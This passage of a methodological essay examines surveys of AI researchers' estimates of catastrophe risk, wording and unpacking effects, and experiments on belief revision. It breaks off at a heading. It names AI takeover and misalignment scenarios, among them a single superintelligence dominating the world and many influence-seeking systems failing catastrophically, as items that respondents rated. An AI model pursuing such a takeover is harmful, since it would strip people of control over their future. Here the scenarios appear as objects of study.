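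The two kinds of question also produce different estimates of the risk. In 2023 the mean was 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment but 9% for an extremely bad outcome, even though the "extremely bad" option gives extinction as its example. In defence of the survey, AI Impacts points out that every respondent answered both kinds of question, and that medians were near 5% across four different wordings. That is good evidence that the typical answer is robust, but it is less reassuring about the means, which differ by seven points. The five-point fall in the mean for an extremely bad outcome, from 14% to 9%, is smaller than this gap between the two kinds of question.

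AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. According to Portfolio.hu, the median answer to the general version of the extinction question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2%. Of those answers, 51% were 10% or higher, and 26% were 25% or higher.

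### Why the median doubled

When the median estimate rises from 5% to 10%, most of the apparent doubling in concern comes from the way people answer. Respondents asked for the probability of an event like AI catastrophe tend to choose round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, with few answers in between. The median therefore stays at 5% until enough people have moved to higher answers, and then jumps to 10% instead of rising gradually.

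Suppose that 51 of 100 people answer 5% or less and the other 49 answer 10% or more, and the median is 5%. If three of the 51 change their answer from 5% to 10%, a majority now answers 10% or more, so the median doubles to 10%. The mean rises by only 0.15 percentage points (3 × 5 / 100).

The published figures suggest that a small shift in answers moved the median estimate of extinction risk from below 10% in 2023 to at least 10% in 2024. In 2023, the share of answers at 10% or above ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three extinction questions. The 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control version, because the other two had medians of 5%, so at most half of their answers could be 10% or higher. Weighting the three versions by number of respondents gives a combined share of between 44% and 48% for 2023. In 2024 the share was 51%, a rise of three to seven points.

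Combining the three versions in the same way gives a mean of about 16.6% for 2023 and 18.2% for 2024. If seven people in every hundred had moved from 5% to 10% and nobody else had changed, the mean would have risen by about a third of a point, not 1.6. Some of the increase must therefore come from higher estimates, either because people with moderate estimates raised them a lot or because the 2024 sample included more people with high ones. Answers to another question in the same AI Impacts survey fit this. The share who said "much slower" AI progress would make them most optimistic rose from 5% to 9%, while the total who preferred some slowing stayed at about a third.

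If the 2024 answers varied as much as the 2023 answers, the rise in the combined mean is a little more than twice its standard error, so random sampling alone would seldom produce a rise this large. This calculation assumes that both samples came from the same kind of people.

The median can also hide a change. The share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5% because both shares are below one half. Whether it stays the same or doubles, the median is therefore weak evidence of how much estimates changed in response to new threat models. The mean and the share above a fixed threshold are more informative.

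### Differences between the samples

| Survey | People invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Two sets of conference participants, a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors | 170 | 31% |
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors from two 2015 conferences | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors from two 2018 conferences | 524 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2022 | A random half of the authors from two 2021 conferences | 738 | 17% |
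| ESPAI 2023 | Authors from six venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | Authors from six venues in 2023 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% |

The pool of invited researchers changed most in 2023, when AI Impacts added two more machine-learning venues and two conferences that cover AI more broadly. Grace and colleagues compared researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the full sample and found very similar opinions on the questions they checked, so the new venues are unlikely to have caused that year's fall in "extremely bad" answers. The choice of venues cannot explain the rise in 2024 either, because AI Impacts used the same six again.

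AI Impacts removed nearly a quarter of the 2,052 replies to the 2024 survey, leaving 1,580, because it had invited those respondents by mistake. Grace and colleagues do not mention such a step in their account of how they prepared the 2023 data. If the mistaken invitations in 2024 came from a fault that was also present the year before, some of the 2023 answers may come from people who did not belong in the sample.

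The response rate may also have fallen by slightly less than it appears to. AI Impacts calculated the 2023 rate of 15% by dividing 2,778 replies by the 18,459 addresses that worked. Dividing by all 20,066 addresses it wrote to would give 14%. The 2024 rate of 10% is 2,052 replies divided by 19,874 addresses. If those 19,874 include addresses that didn't work, the comparable fall is from 14% to 10%.

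The 2024 round probably under-represents researchers at leading AI companies, who are the people most likely to have seen unreleased systems. They may also hear about new threat models sooner, because many of the people who write them work at the same companies. If these researchers have been dropping out of the sample, the surveys increasingly measure academic opinion. The published results do not show whether that makes the average too high or too low.

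### Researchers who did not answer

In every round since 2016, roughly 80% or more of the invited researchers did not respond. Whether this matters depends on why they did not reply. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader who signs as "lilly" argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey and would probably have given lower estimates. She credited AI Impacts with trying to reduce the problem but remained sceptical of any survey with a 15% response rate.

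Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 invitation to take the survey because of its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He argued that framing questions around extinction promotes the idea that AI poses an existential threat.

AI Impacts had anticipated part of this. Its emails described the subject vaguely so that people could not easily use their views to decide whether to take part. It also tested payment on two small groups, found that people offered $50 replied at a substantially higher rate, and then extended the offer to everyone. Payment attracts people whether or not they are worried about AI. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias and found that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. However, they could only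 compare traits they knew for people who never replied, and those did not include opinions.

AI Impacts replies more directly that if interest in AI risk decided who took part, one would expect the sample to be full of people who had already thought hard about the subject. But only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The 5% median among those who had given it little or no thought also supports this reply.

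This is a good answer to the worry that a few enthusiasts produced the 5%, since removing them would leave the median unchanged. It is a weaker answer to the case of Dietterich, who had considered the subject and rejected the survey's approach, because respondents who had barely thought about AI risk cannot stand in for people like him. The 10.3% is also hard to interpret without the figure for the whole field. If only 3% of all AI researchers had thought a great deal about AI risk, a sample with 10% would be heavily skewed. Grace and colleagues note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, so such a skew could raise the mean even if the median did not change.

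In 2023, 57.8% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, but selective participation could have inflated that share. If people with such views were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up only about 41% of the researchers invited, and the median among everyone invited would be below 5%. A ratio of 1.4 to 1 would be enough to bring their share down to about half. A difference of that size would not be surprising, even with vague invitations.

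A constant bias would do less harm to comparisons over time, because it would push each round in the same direction, but a changing bias could look like a change in opinion. Suppose that 46% of the 2023 answers to the extinction questions, the middle of the possible range, were 10% or higher. If researchers with those views became about a fifth more likely to reply, relative to their colleagues, between 2023 and 2024, the share would rise to 51% without anyone changing their mind. The response rate fell by much more than a fifth over the same period, so a shift of that size could easily have occurred. The 2024 increase may well be real, but it can't be distinguished from a modest change in who responded using the survey alone.

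### Questions about particular arguments and scenarios

ESPAI's questions about specific arguments come closer to measuring how researchers respond to a threat model. In one, respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a highly capable AI system will carry out its instructions to the letter even where they differ from what people meant. They then say whether the argument points at an important problem. The share who called the problem very important or among the most important in the field rose from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% in both years, and the median was 5%.

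More researchers had come to take this failure mode seriously, but the group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe was no higher. Some may think the problem is important because they expect work on it to succeed. Others may have seen a mild version of it in chatbots that follow the letter of a request but not its intent, and consider it important for products but not deadly. Most respondents did not think working on the problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, which suggests that many considered it serious but not urgent.

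A second set of questions concerns the intelligence explosion, the feedback loop behind the fast-takeover scenario. Respondents read an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, then rate how likely the argument is to be broadly correct. In 2016, half chose "about even" (41% to 60%) or higher, and half chose "unlikely" or "quite unlikely". The median answer was "about even" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median chance given to explosive progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence was 20% in all three rounds.

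Over those years, Christiano and others described catastrophes in which no single machine suddenly takes over. Researchers persuaded by these accounts might have lowered their probability of a sudden takeover. The survey answers don't suggest that many did, but they measure belief in the feedback loop, not in a takeover. Someone can expect explosive progress and still think that thousands of competing systems will share it.

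Support for safety research rose much more than the risk estimates. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), based on the 2019 survey by Zhang and her colleagues, reports that 68% of respondents wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in 2016. The survey defined safety broadly, including robustness and obedience to the operator's intentions, so some of that rise may come from the wording. But ESPAI, using its own definition, found 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024, which suggests that most of the change since 2016 is real. Researchers can support more safety work because AI systems have entered everyday use, without changing their view of whether those systems could end humanity.

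In 2023 AI Impacts also asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, and it repeated the question in 2024. The table gives the share of respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the five scenarios that ranked highest in 2023. Portfolio.hu reports a single range for the last three scenarios.

| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% | 83% |
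| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |

Concern about four of the five scenarios fell by one to four points, and concern about inequality changed by two points at most. These changes are small, and the four falls are not independent evidence, because a respondent who is relaxed about one scenario is probably relaxed about the others. Still, estimates of extinction risk rose in the same round. The total risk that people report is evidently not the sum of their concern about the scenarios at the top of the list.

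The ratings measure concern, not probability. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. False information scores highest, though hardly anyone would call it the most likely cause of extinction. Scenarios closer to extinction rank much lower. In 2024, 46% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with the wrong goals, and 43% about AI that causes a catastrophe.

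The 2023 questionnaire included an item on authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, two years before "AI-enabled coups" became a label. The two scenarios overlap, but an authoritarian ruler already holds the state that a coup would have to seize. A respondent who rated the 2023 item highly had already thought about at least part of the coup scenario, so she might have raised her overall risk estimate only slightly when she first read about coups.

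Ratings of a ready-made list can also exaggerate how much people think about a scenario. Portfolio.hu contrasts them with another survey, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern and only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about other things day to day. But they suggest that most researchers estimate the probability of extinction only when surveyed, rather than updating it as new scenarios appear.

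## Experiments on how naming a risk changes its estimate

If researchers estimate the probability of extinction only when a questionnaire asks for it, the wording of the question can affect their answer. Since 2022, ESPAI has tested this by giving random groups different versions of its extinction question. Psychologists had found decades earlier that people tend to give an event a higher probability when its possible causes are spelled out. That finding makes it harder to compare estimates from before and after a threat model was named, because naming a new route to catastrophe also gives readers a more detailed description of the catastrophe.

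### ESPAI's randomised questions

In 2022 the median answer to ESPAI's loss-of-control version was 10%, compared with 5% for the general version, even though the general version includes the loss-of-control event. If all researchers had given coherent estimates, the general version would have had the higher median and mean, apart from chance differences between the groups.

The two groups were separate and small, with 149 and 162 people. Grace suggested that the median was very close to the divide between 5% and 10%, the two round numbers that people favour. If exactly half of all researchers would answer 10% or more to either version, each group's median would be about equally likely to be 5% or 10%, and about one time in four only the loss-of-control group would have a median of 10%.

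That explains the medians better than the means, which were almost five points apart. Given how widely the answers varied, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The 2023 round was a much stronger test because 1,321 people answered the general version and 661 answered the loss-of-control version. The medians were the same as before, and the means differed by about three points. With groups this large, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time.

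The difference seems to arise because the narrower wording, which names loss of control, drew more high answers. Grace and colleagues report that in both years the middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points for the general version and 29 for the loss-of-control version. The top quarter of answers must therefore have started at 24% or lower for the general version and at 29% or higher for the loss-of-control version.

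One explanation is that "inability to control" gives respondents a cause to picture. Another is that some of them misread the question. Someone who takes it to mean "if humans fail to control AI, how likely is extinction?" is estimating a conditional probability, which can coherently be higher than the probability of the general event. Showing the same people both versions side by side and asking them to explain their answers would help separate these explanations.

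The version with a 100-year limit also describes a narrower event than the general version, but it doesn't mention a cause. Its mean was 1.8 points lower than the general version's. This fits the rule that an event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, although a gap that small could be chance. Since narrowing the event did not by itself raise the estimates, the mention of a cause is the more likely explanation for the loss-of-control result.

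In Portfolio's 2024 figures, the mean for all three versions together almost equals the mean for the general version alone, so the two narrower versions must also have averaged about 18% between them. That average doesn't show whether the loss-of-control version still drew higher answers than the general one, because lower answers to the 100-year version could have offset them. Since the general median rose to 10%, the earlier gap in medians could have persisted only if the loss-of-control median rose too.

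Wording has a larger effect on ESPAI's forecasts of timing. In 2023 the respondents collectively gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Grace and colleagues list this exercise among the possible causes of the gap. Thinking about particular occupations may make it harder to imagine machines taking over all of them.

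### Fault trees and support theory

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the classic experiment on incomplete lists as *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, and theirs showed reasons a car might not start. Some participants saw a full set of branches, ending in "all other problems". Others saw a tree with several major branches missing. Both groups estimated how often each branch would be responsible.

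The missing causes still belonged under "all other problems". If people with the full tree give 40% to certain branches and 10% to "all other problems", people whose tree omits those branches should give "all other problems" 50%. Participants with the pruned tree did raise their estimate for "all other problems", but by much less than the share that people with the full tree gave the missing causes. They treated the pruned tree as more complete than it was.

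Part of this behaviour may be reasonable, because someone who assumes that a competent engineer drew the diagram could infer that anything left off it is rare. The two sets of answers are also inconsistent, but the comparison does not show which set is closer to the truth, since the full tree may have led people to overrate the branches it listed.

In that experiment the car has already failed to start, so the causes must add up to 100% and a longer list can only redistribute probability among them. An AI catastrophe may never happen, which means that a longer list of routes to one can also take probability from "no catastrophe". Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) covers this case. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of "support",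 written s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, when B is the alternative, is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The unpacking effect comes from an assumption about s. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, which do not overlap, the support for A described as a whole is at most the support for A₁ plus the support for A₂. Suppose a forecaster's support is 1 for "AI catastrophe" and 9 for "no catastrophe", so she judges the risk to be 10%. A questionnaire then asks her about a catastrophe in which AI escapes control, people misuse AI, or something else goes wrong. If her support for those parts is 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the total is 1.5, and her estimate rises to 1.5 / 10.5, or about 14.3%. The forecaster in the earlier example went from 10% to 14.5% after she learned of a wholly new scenario and gave it 5%, so a reader could hardly tell from the totals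 alone which of the two had learned of a new scenario.

Tversky and Koehler gave two explanations for the effect. A detailed description may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, and it may draw more attention to possibilities they had already considered. Of the two, only the reminder can be a good reason to raise an estimate.

The theory applies equally to good outcomes. If a questionnaire spelled out ways humanity could avoid catastrophe, and this raised the support for "no catastrophe" from 9 to 12, the same forecaster's estimate would fall to 1/13, or about 7.7%. Published threat models describe ways catastrophe could happen, so if unpacking affects their readers at all, it should mostly raise their estimates.

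ESPAI's loss-of-control question describes one way the catastrophe could happen without listing the others, so ordinary unpacking does not fully explain why it got higher answers than the general question. For that to happen, people must find more support for one cause of the catastrophe than for the catastrophe described in general terms.

### A laboratory test of the ratio rule

In *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2024) tested whether people follow the ratio rule when they observe an event they had not foreseen. Their 2022 working paper describes the task in detail.

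The first experiment recruited 344 participants at two German universities. They watched 20 draws from an urn, with each ball put back before the next draw. The urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, but participants did not know these numbers. They estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw. The experimenters then brought out a second urn that they had kept hidden and showed participants one ball from it. This ball carried a new prize, worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others. The experimenters emptied all 15 of the second urn's balls into the original urn, and participants estimated the probabilities again, now for three prizes. The payment scheme rewarded honest estimates.

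A real surprise is hard to arrange in a laboratory, because experimenters deceive participants if they say nothing will change and then change something that affects the participants' pay. Becker and colleagues therefore ran two versions. In one, they told participants that the urn contained "two and only two prizes", but made the draw that determined payment for the first selling price before the second urn appeared, so the surprise could not affect that payment. In the other, the surprise affected that payment, but participants had heard beforehand that someone might add new balls.

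With the new prize at 20%, the correct probabilities for the two old prizes fell from 40% and 60% to 32% and 48%, which kept their ratio at two to three. In the sessions without a warning, participants lowered their estimates by about 10 points for the smaller of the old prizes and 13 for the larger, close to the correct 8 and 12. Across the four combinations of warning and prize, the average change in the ratio was between −0.04 and +0.02. In a Bayesian test, the data were between 7 and 16 times as likely under an unchanged ratio as under the alternative considered. Participants' scores on a reasoning test did not predict how far they departed from the rule.

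The rule described the average better than it described individuals. Only 68 of the 343 people in the analysis kept exactly the same ratio, and most of the others changed it slightly. These changes roughly cancelled out, except in the sessions with a warning and a high new prize, where 61 people moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other. Becker and colleagues rejected the rule for that group in one of their tests, although the changes were small there too.

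Applying this result to AI forecasts requires caution, because the rule was plainly correct for the urn. The experimenters told participants that the second urn contained none of the old prizes, and everyone watched its contents being added to the old ones. Unlike the arguments in many published threat models, the new balls gave no evidence about the old possibilities.

In later experiments by Becker and colleagues, participants faced a possible "regime change", in which the old relationships might no longer hold. They eventually replaced their picture of the old world with a completely different one. A reader who takes Christiano's *What failure looks like* as one more route to catastrophe is in much the same position as someone who sees new balls go into the urn. If she instead takes it as proof that the older picture of a sudden takeover was mistaken, her position is closer to the regime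 change, and the ratios between her old probabilities may change.

In another experiment, 174 students in Warwick drew marbles from virtual urns without knowing which colours were in them. After each draw they gave a probability for every colour they had seen and another for any colour they had not. When a new colour appeared, the researchers again found no significant change in the ratios between the old colours' probabilities after correcting for the number of tests. The evidence was weaker than in the first experiment. For some comparisons the data hardly favoured an unchanged ratio over a changed one, and a button that filled in the previous answers may have encouraged people to leave their estimates alone.

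The same students showed an unpacking effect. The researchers report in slides from 2023 that the students' unpacked estimate was significantly larger than the probability they had originally reserved for unseen colours. Some of that increase may have been justified, because drawing a marble of a new colour is evidence that the colour isn't very rare. But the result shows that obeying the ratio rule doesn't prevent a description effect. A forecaster can keep scenario A three times as likely as scenario B and still give the new scenario too much probability.

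Before the second urn appeared in the first experiment, 182 of the 193 people who had heard the warning gave the two known prizes probabilities that added up to exactly 100%, leaving no probability for a new prize. They may have been describing the urn as it stood, without any view on what would happen to it later. If people estimate AI risk in the same way, a new scenario should raise their total estimates.

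### Estimates before and after an argument

Two studies more closely resemble the real situation, in which people encounter an argument about AI and revise their estimates. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, most of them in one large round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated again. In the large round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. AI Impacts puts the average increase at about 1.3%, a small change from a starting mean of 24%.

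One of the eleven texts was a placebo. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it contained only the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising estimates, so two of the genuine arguments did no better than the placebo. With roughly 45 people per text, this ranking is rough, and AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy".

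The texts that raised estimates most described ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next, and one about the dynamics between many agents was near the bottom. The least effective text cited expert opinion. A reader's comment gives a plausible explanation. The text mentioned experts who put the probability of extinction at around 5%, while the median respondent had started at 11%, so some people may have moved towards the experts' figure. A threat model published with its author's own probability could similarly lower the estimates of readers who had started higher.

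Small changes in presentation had large effects on people's estimates. In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. In later rounds without counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. People who chose between buttons, including one for less than 1%, gave substantially lower starting estimates than people who used a slider or typed a number. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the questionnaire gave the odds of some rare events as examples.

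The other study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed the audience of a public book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes presenting the argument of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

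About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Kestin and Soares adapted ESPAI's general question by telling respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and by offering seven ranges instead of asking for a number. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one, and 6 gave a lower one.

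The change depended on how much people said they had already heard or read about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

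One would expect this pattern if the talk told newcomers about possibilities that the others had already taken into account. The groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers moved more. But people who know little about a subject usually have less settled opinions, and almost any persuasive talk would move them further. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, which is too few people to support a conclusion about experts.

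The answers about confidence fit persuasion somewhat better than the discovery of an overlooked scenario. People who learn that they missed one danger have a reason to wonder what else they missed, and so to be less sure of their estimates. But mean confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most, by 0.80, among people who had previously heard only a little. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise as a sense of greater clarity, which is compatible with either explanation.

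The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median estimate before the event was about ten times ESPAI's 5%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this self-selection. They also acknowledge that people who had just heard the case for danger may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates. Anonymous answers would have reduced that pressure but not removed it. Both researchers had also been on stage, and one of them had written the book under discussion.

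The study had no control group that answered the questions twice with an unrelated talk in between, so it did not measure how many people would have changed their answer anyway. With ranges this wide, a person who hesitates between 58% and 62% can move the recorded figure by 20 points. Random hesitation would push about as many people down as up, so it cannot easily explain 29 increases against 6 decreases. Pressure to agree with the speaker could explain the imbalance. A control group that heard an equally forceful talk on another subject would not have felt that pressure, so a better comparison would be a talk by someone equally persuasive who argued that the risk is low.

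### How to separate a new possibility from a new description

A reader may raise her estimate after reading about a scenario because she learned of a possibility she had left out, in which case the increase is justified. Or the text may have made it easier to picture a danger she had already counted, in which case the increase is only an effect of the description. Comparing her estimates from immediately before and after reading cannot separate these explanations, because the text gives her new information and makes the danger more vivid at the same time.

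ESPAI's design can reveal an artefact of wording because one event contains the other. No new information could justify a higher probability for the narrower event, so if people have understood the questions, any excess must come from the wording. The design can't detect distortions too small to push the narrower estimate above the broader one. If coherent researchers would give loss of control 8% and the wording raises this to 15%, the answer is still below the 16% for the general version.

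A more sensitive experiment would separate the moment when people learn of a scenario from the moment when a question mentions it. Half the participants would read a neutral description of an unfamiliar scenario, and the other half a text on something unrelated. Some weeks later everyone would estimate the total risk. Within each half, some would get a plain question and others a question that lists the scenario. The means might look like this (the numbers are invented):

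| | Plain question | Question lists the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Read an unrelated text | 10% | 13% |
| Read about the scenario | 12% | 13% |

The plain question mentions no scenario, so the two-point difference in the first column comes from what people learned weeks earlier. Listing the scenario adds one point among those who already knew it, which is the effect of the description. It adds three points among those who did not, because they also learn about the scenario. If both groups had instead answered 10% to the plain question and 13% with the scenario listed, the whole increase would look like an artefact of the description. The same numbers could appear if people had forgotten the scenario, so the researchers would also have to check whether they still remembered it.

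The description would have to be neutral, since an argument for the scenario gives readers evidence as well as awareness. A third group could read both the description and the argument, which would show how much of the usual response to a published threat model comes from awareness and how much from evidence. Participants could also give separate probabilities for two older scenarios, as participants in the urn experiments had to for the old prizes, so that the same data would test the ratio rule.

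Another version of the experiment would give participants a list of ways AI development could go well that they already know. If reading it lowered their estimates of catastrophe by three points, a three-point rise after reading an equally familiar list of dangers would be no reason to think that anyone had discovered a new risk.

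## The 2020 survey of risk scenarios and the test of proportional rescaling

Testing the ratio rule on AI forecasts requires separate probabilities for at least two scenarios, and most surveys cover only total risk. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett collected separate probabilities from people who work on AI safety and governance. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts. Seventy-five (56%) replied, compared with 10% to 21% in the four ESPAI rounds.

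Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and gave the probability that it had happened in each of five ways or through "other scenarios". The five were:

- "Superintelligence": a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what people value.
- Part 2 of *What failure looks like*: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once the systems are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
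- Part 1 of *What failure looks like*: AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- War: developments in AI worsen a conflict between humans, which ends in a catastrophe that would not have happened without them.
- Misuse: someone intentionally uses AI to cause the catastrophe, other than in a war of the kind just described.

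The first three scenarios come from Bostrom and Christiano. For war and misuse, Clarke and colleagues referred respondents to texts by Allan Dafoe (2018) and Holden Karnofsky (2016).

The answers are shares of the total risk. Someone who gives AI catastrophe 10% overall and war a 20% share puts the chance of a catastrophe through war at 2%. Comparing two scenarios does not require the total, because it cancels out. If C is the catastrophe, and A and B are two of the ways it could happen, then

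P(A | C) / P(B | C) = P(A) / P(B).

The ratio rule therefore applies to the shares as it does to ordinary probabilities. This is useful because the respondents disagreed widely about the total. Clarke reported in a forum comment that the median was 10% and the mean 23%. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on Astral Codex Ten summarising the unpublished full paper, Scott Alexander gave a range of 0.1% to 100%.

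### The answers

None of the five scenarios was a clear favourite. The median share for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and the mean was between 15% and 18%, while "other scenarios" had a higher median of 20%. This surprised Alexander, who had expected war and misuse to rank above superintelligence because people could cause a disaster with AI before anyone built a machine that powerful.

The averages were similar across scenarios, but individual answers differed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a share of 70% or more. Yet 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. For superintelligence, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and the average distance from the mean was 13 percentage points. That distance would have been zero if all respondents had agreed, and about 28 points if they had split into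 six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

Most respondents also had little confidence in their estimates. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing answers at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair dice).

Alexander reports a slight tendency for people to worry more about scenarios close to their own work. People in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave more to failures of optimisation. From the graphs, he estimated the difference as roughly 10% versus 15%. The averages therefore depend partly on the mix of policy and technical researchers in the sample.

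The first three scenarios all involve AI systems with the wrong goals. The median respondent gave them 50% in total, while the separate medians add up to 37.5% at most. Both figures can be correct because a high answer for one scenario raises a person's total but doesn't raise that scenario's median if most other people answer low. For example, if three people gave the scenarios 40%, 5% and 5%; 5%, 40% and 5%; and 5%, 5% and 40%, each person's total would be 50%, but the median for each scenario would be 5%, and the three medians would add up to 15%.

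For the same reason, the medians for all six options add up to only 70% to 82.5%. The six means would total 100% if everyone had given all six shares and made them total 100%, but the published ranges allow a total of up to 115%. Clarke and colleagues told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each mean may come from a different set of people, which could push the total above 100%.

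### Problems with the definition and the categories

The survey defined an existential catastrophe as an event in which intelligent life that began on Earth dies out too early or loses, for good, a very large part of what it could have achieved. It counted such a catastrophe as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently.

That wording also covers harm from too little AI. In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader described a world that has not built human-level AI by 2050 and suffers a nuclear war that a safe system would have prevented. The survey's organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so clearly in the instructions. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. Schuett accepted the criticism, but guessed that most participants had not thought of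 these cases and that the problem probably had little effect on the results.

The effect on an individual's shares could be large. Suppose a respondent gives AI catastrophe a 10% probability in total, including 3% for superintelligence and 2% for misuse. Those two scenarios then have shares of 30% and 20%. If the respondent also counts disasters that better AI would have prevented, and gives those 5%, the total rises to 15% and the shares fall to 20% and 13.3%. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore report different shares, depending on whether they counted those disasters.

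The ratio of superintelligence to misuse is three to two under both readings, so this flaw affects a test of the ratio rule less than it affects the shares themselves. It would still distort ratios that involve war if some respondents counted the 2050 nuclear war under "war" and others counted it under "other scenarios".

Overlaps between the scenarios are a more serious problem for ratios. The descriptions rule out some overlaps. Part 1 of *What failure looks like* excludes cases where superintelligence or part 2 also occurs, and misuse excludes wars that AI made possible. But they don't separate superintelligence from part 2 if many systems seek influence and one of them then outgrows the rest. A respondent could count that future under either scenario or under both, and counting it under both would also inflate her total for the three scenarios about misaligned AI.

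The organisers knew about the difficulty before they sent the survey out. They had tested drafts in about ten calls, in which a volunteer answered the questions while thinking aloud. In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, Clarke recalls that when they followed one tester's advice on whether to make the scenarios mutually exclusive, the next tester suggested changing it back. He suspects that even people who were happy with the categories may have interpreted them differently, which organisers cannot detect from the numbers alone. He thinks more open questions, or interviews, might have worked better.

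Clarke also regrets that the group did not preregister its analysis by committing to its hypotheses and methods before seeing the data. Its first conclusions turned out to be flawed, and the group had to start again. This makes any pattern the organisers noticed after seeing the data less convincing, but it doesn't cast doubt on the medians and means as a record of what people answered.

Clarke and colleagues have published only an abbreviated version of the results, and had promised participants that only the three of them would see the raw answers. The published medians for superintelligence and misuse cannot show how any one participant weighed the two against each other, which is the comparison the ratio rule concerns.

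### What the 69% result can show

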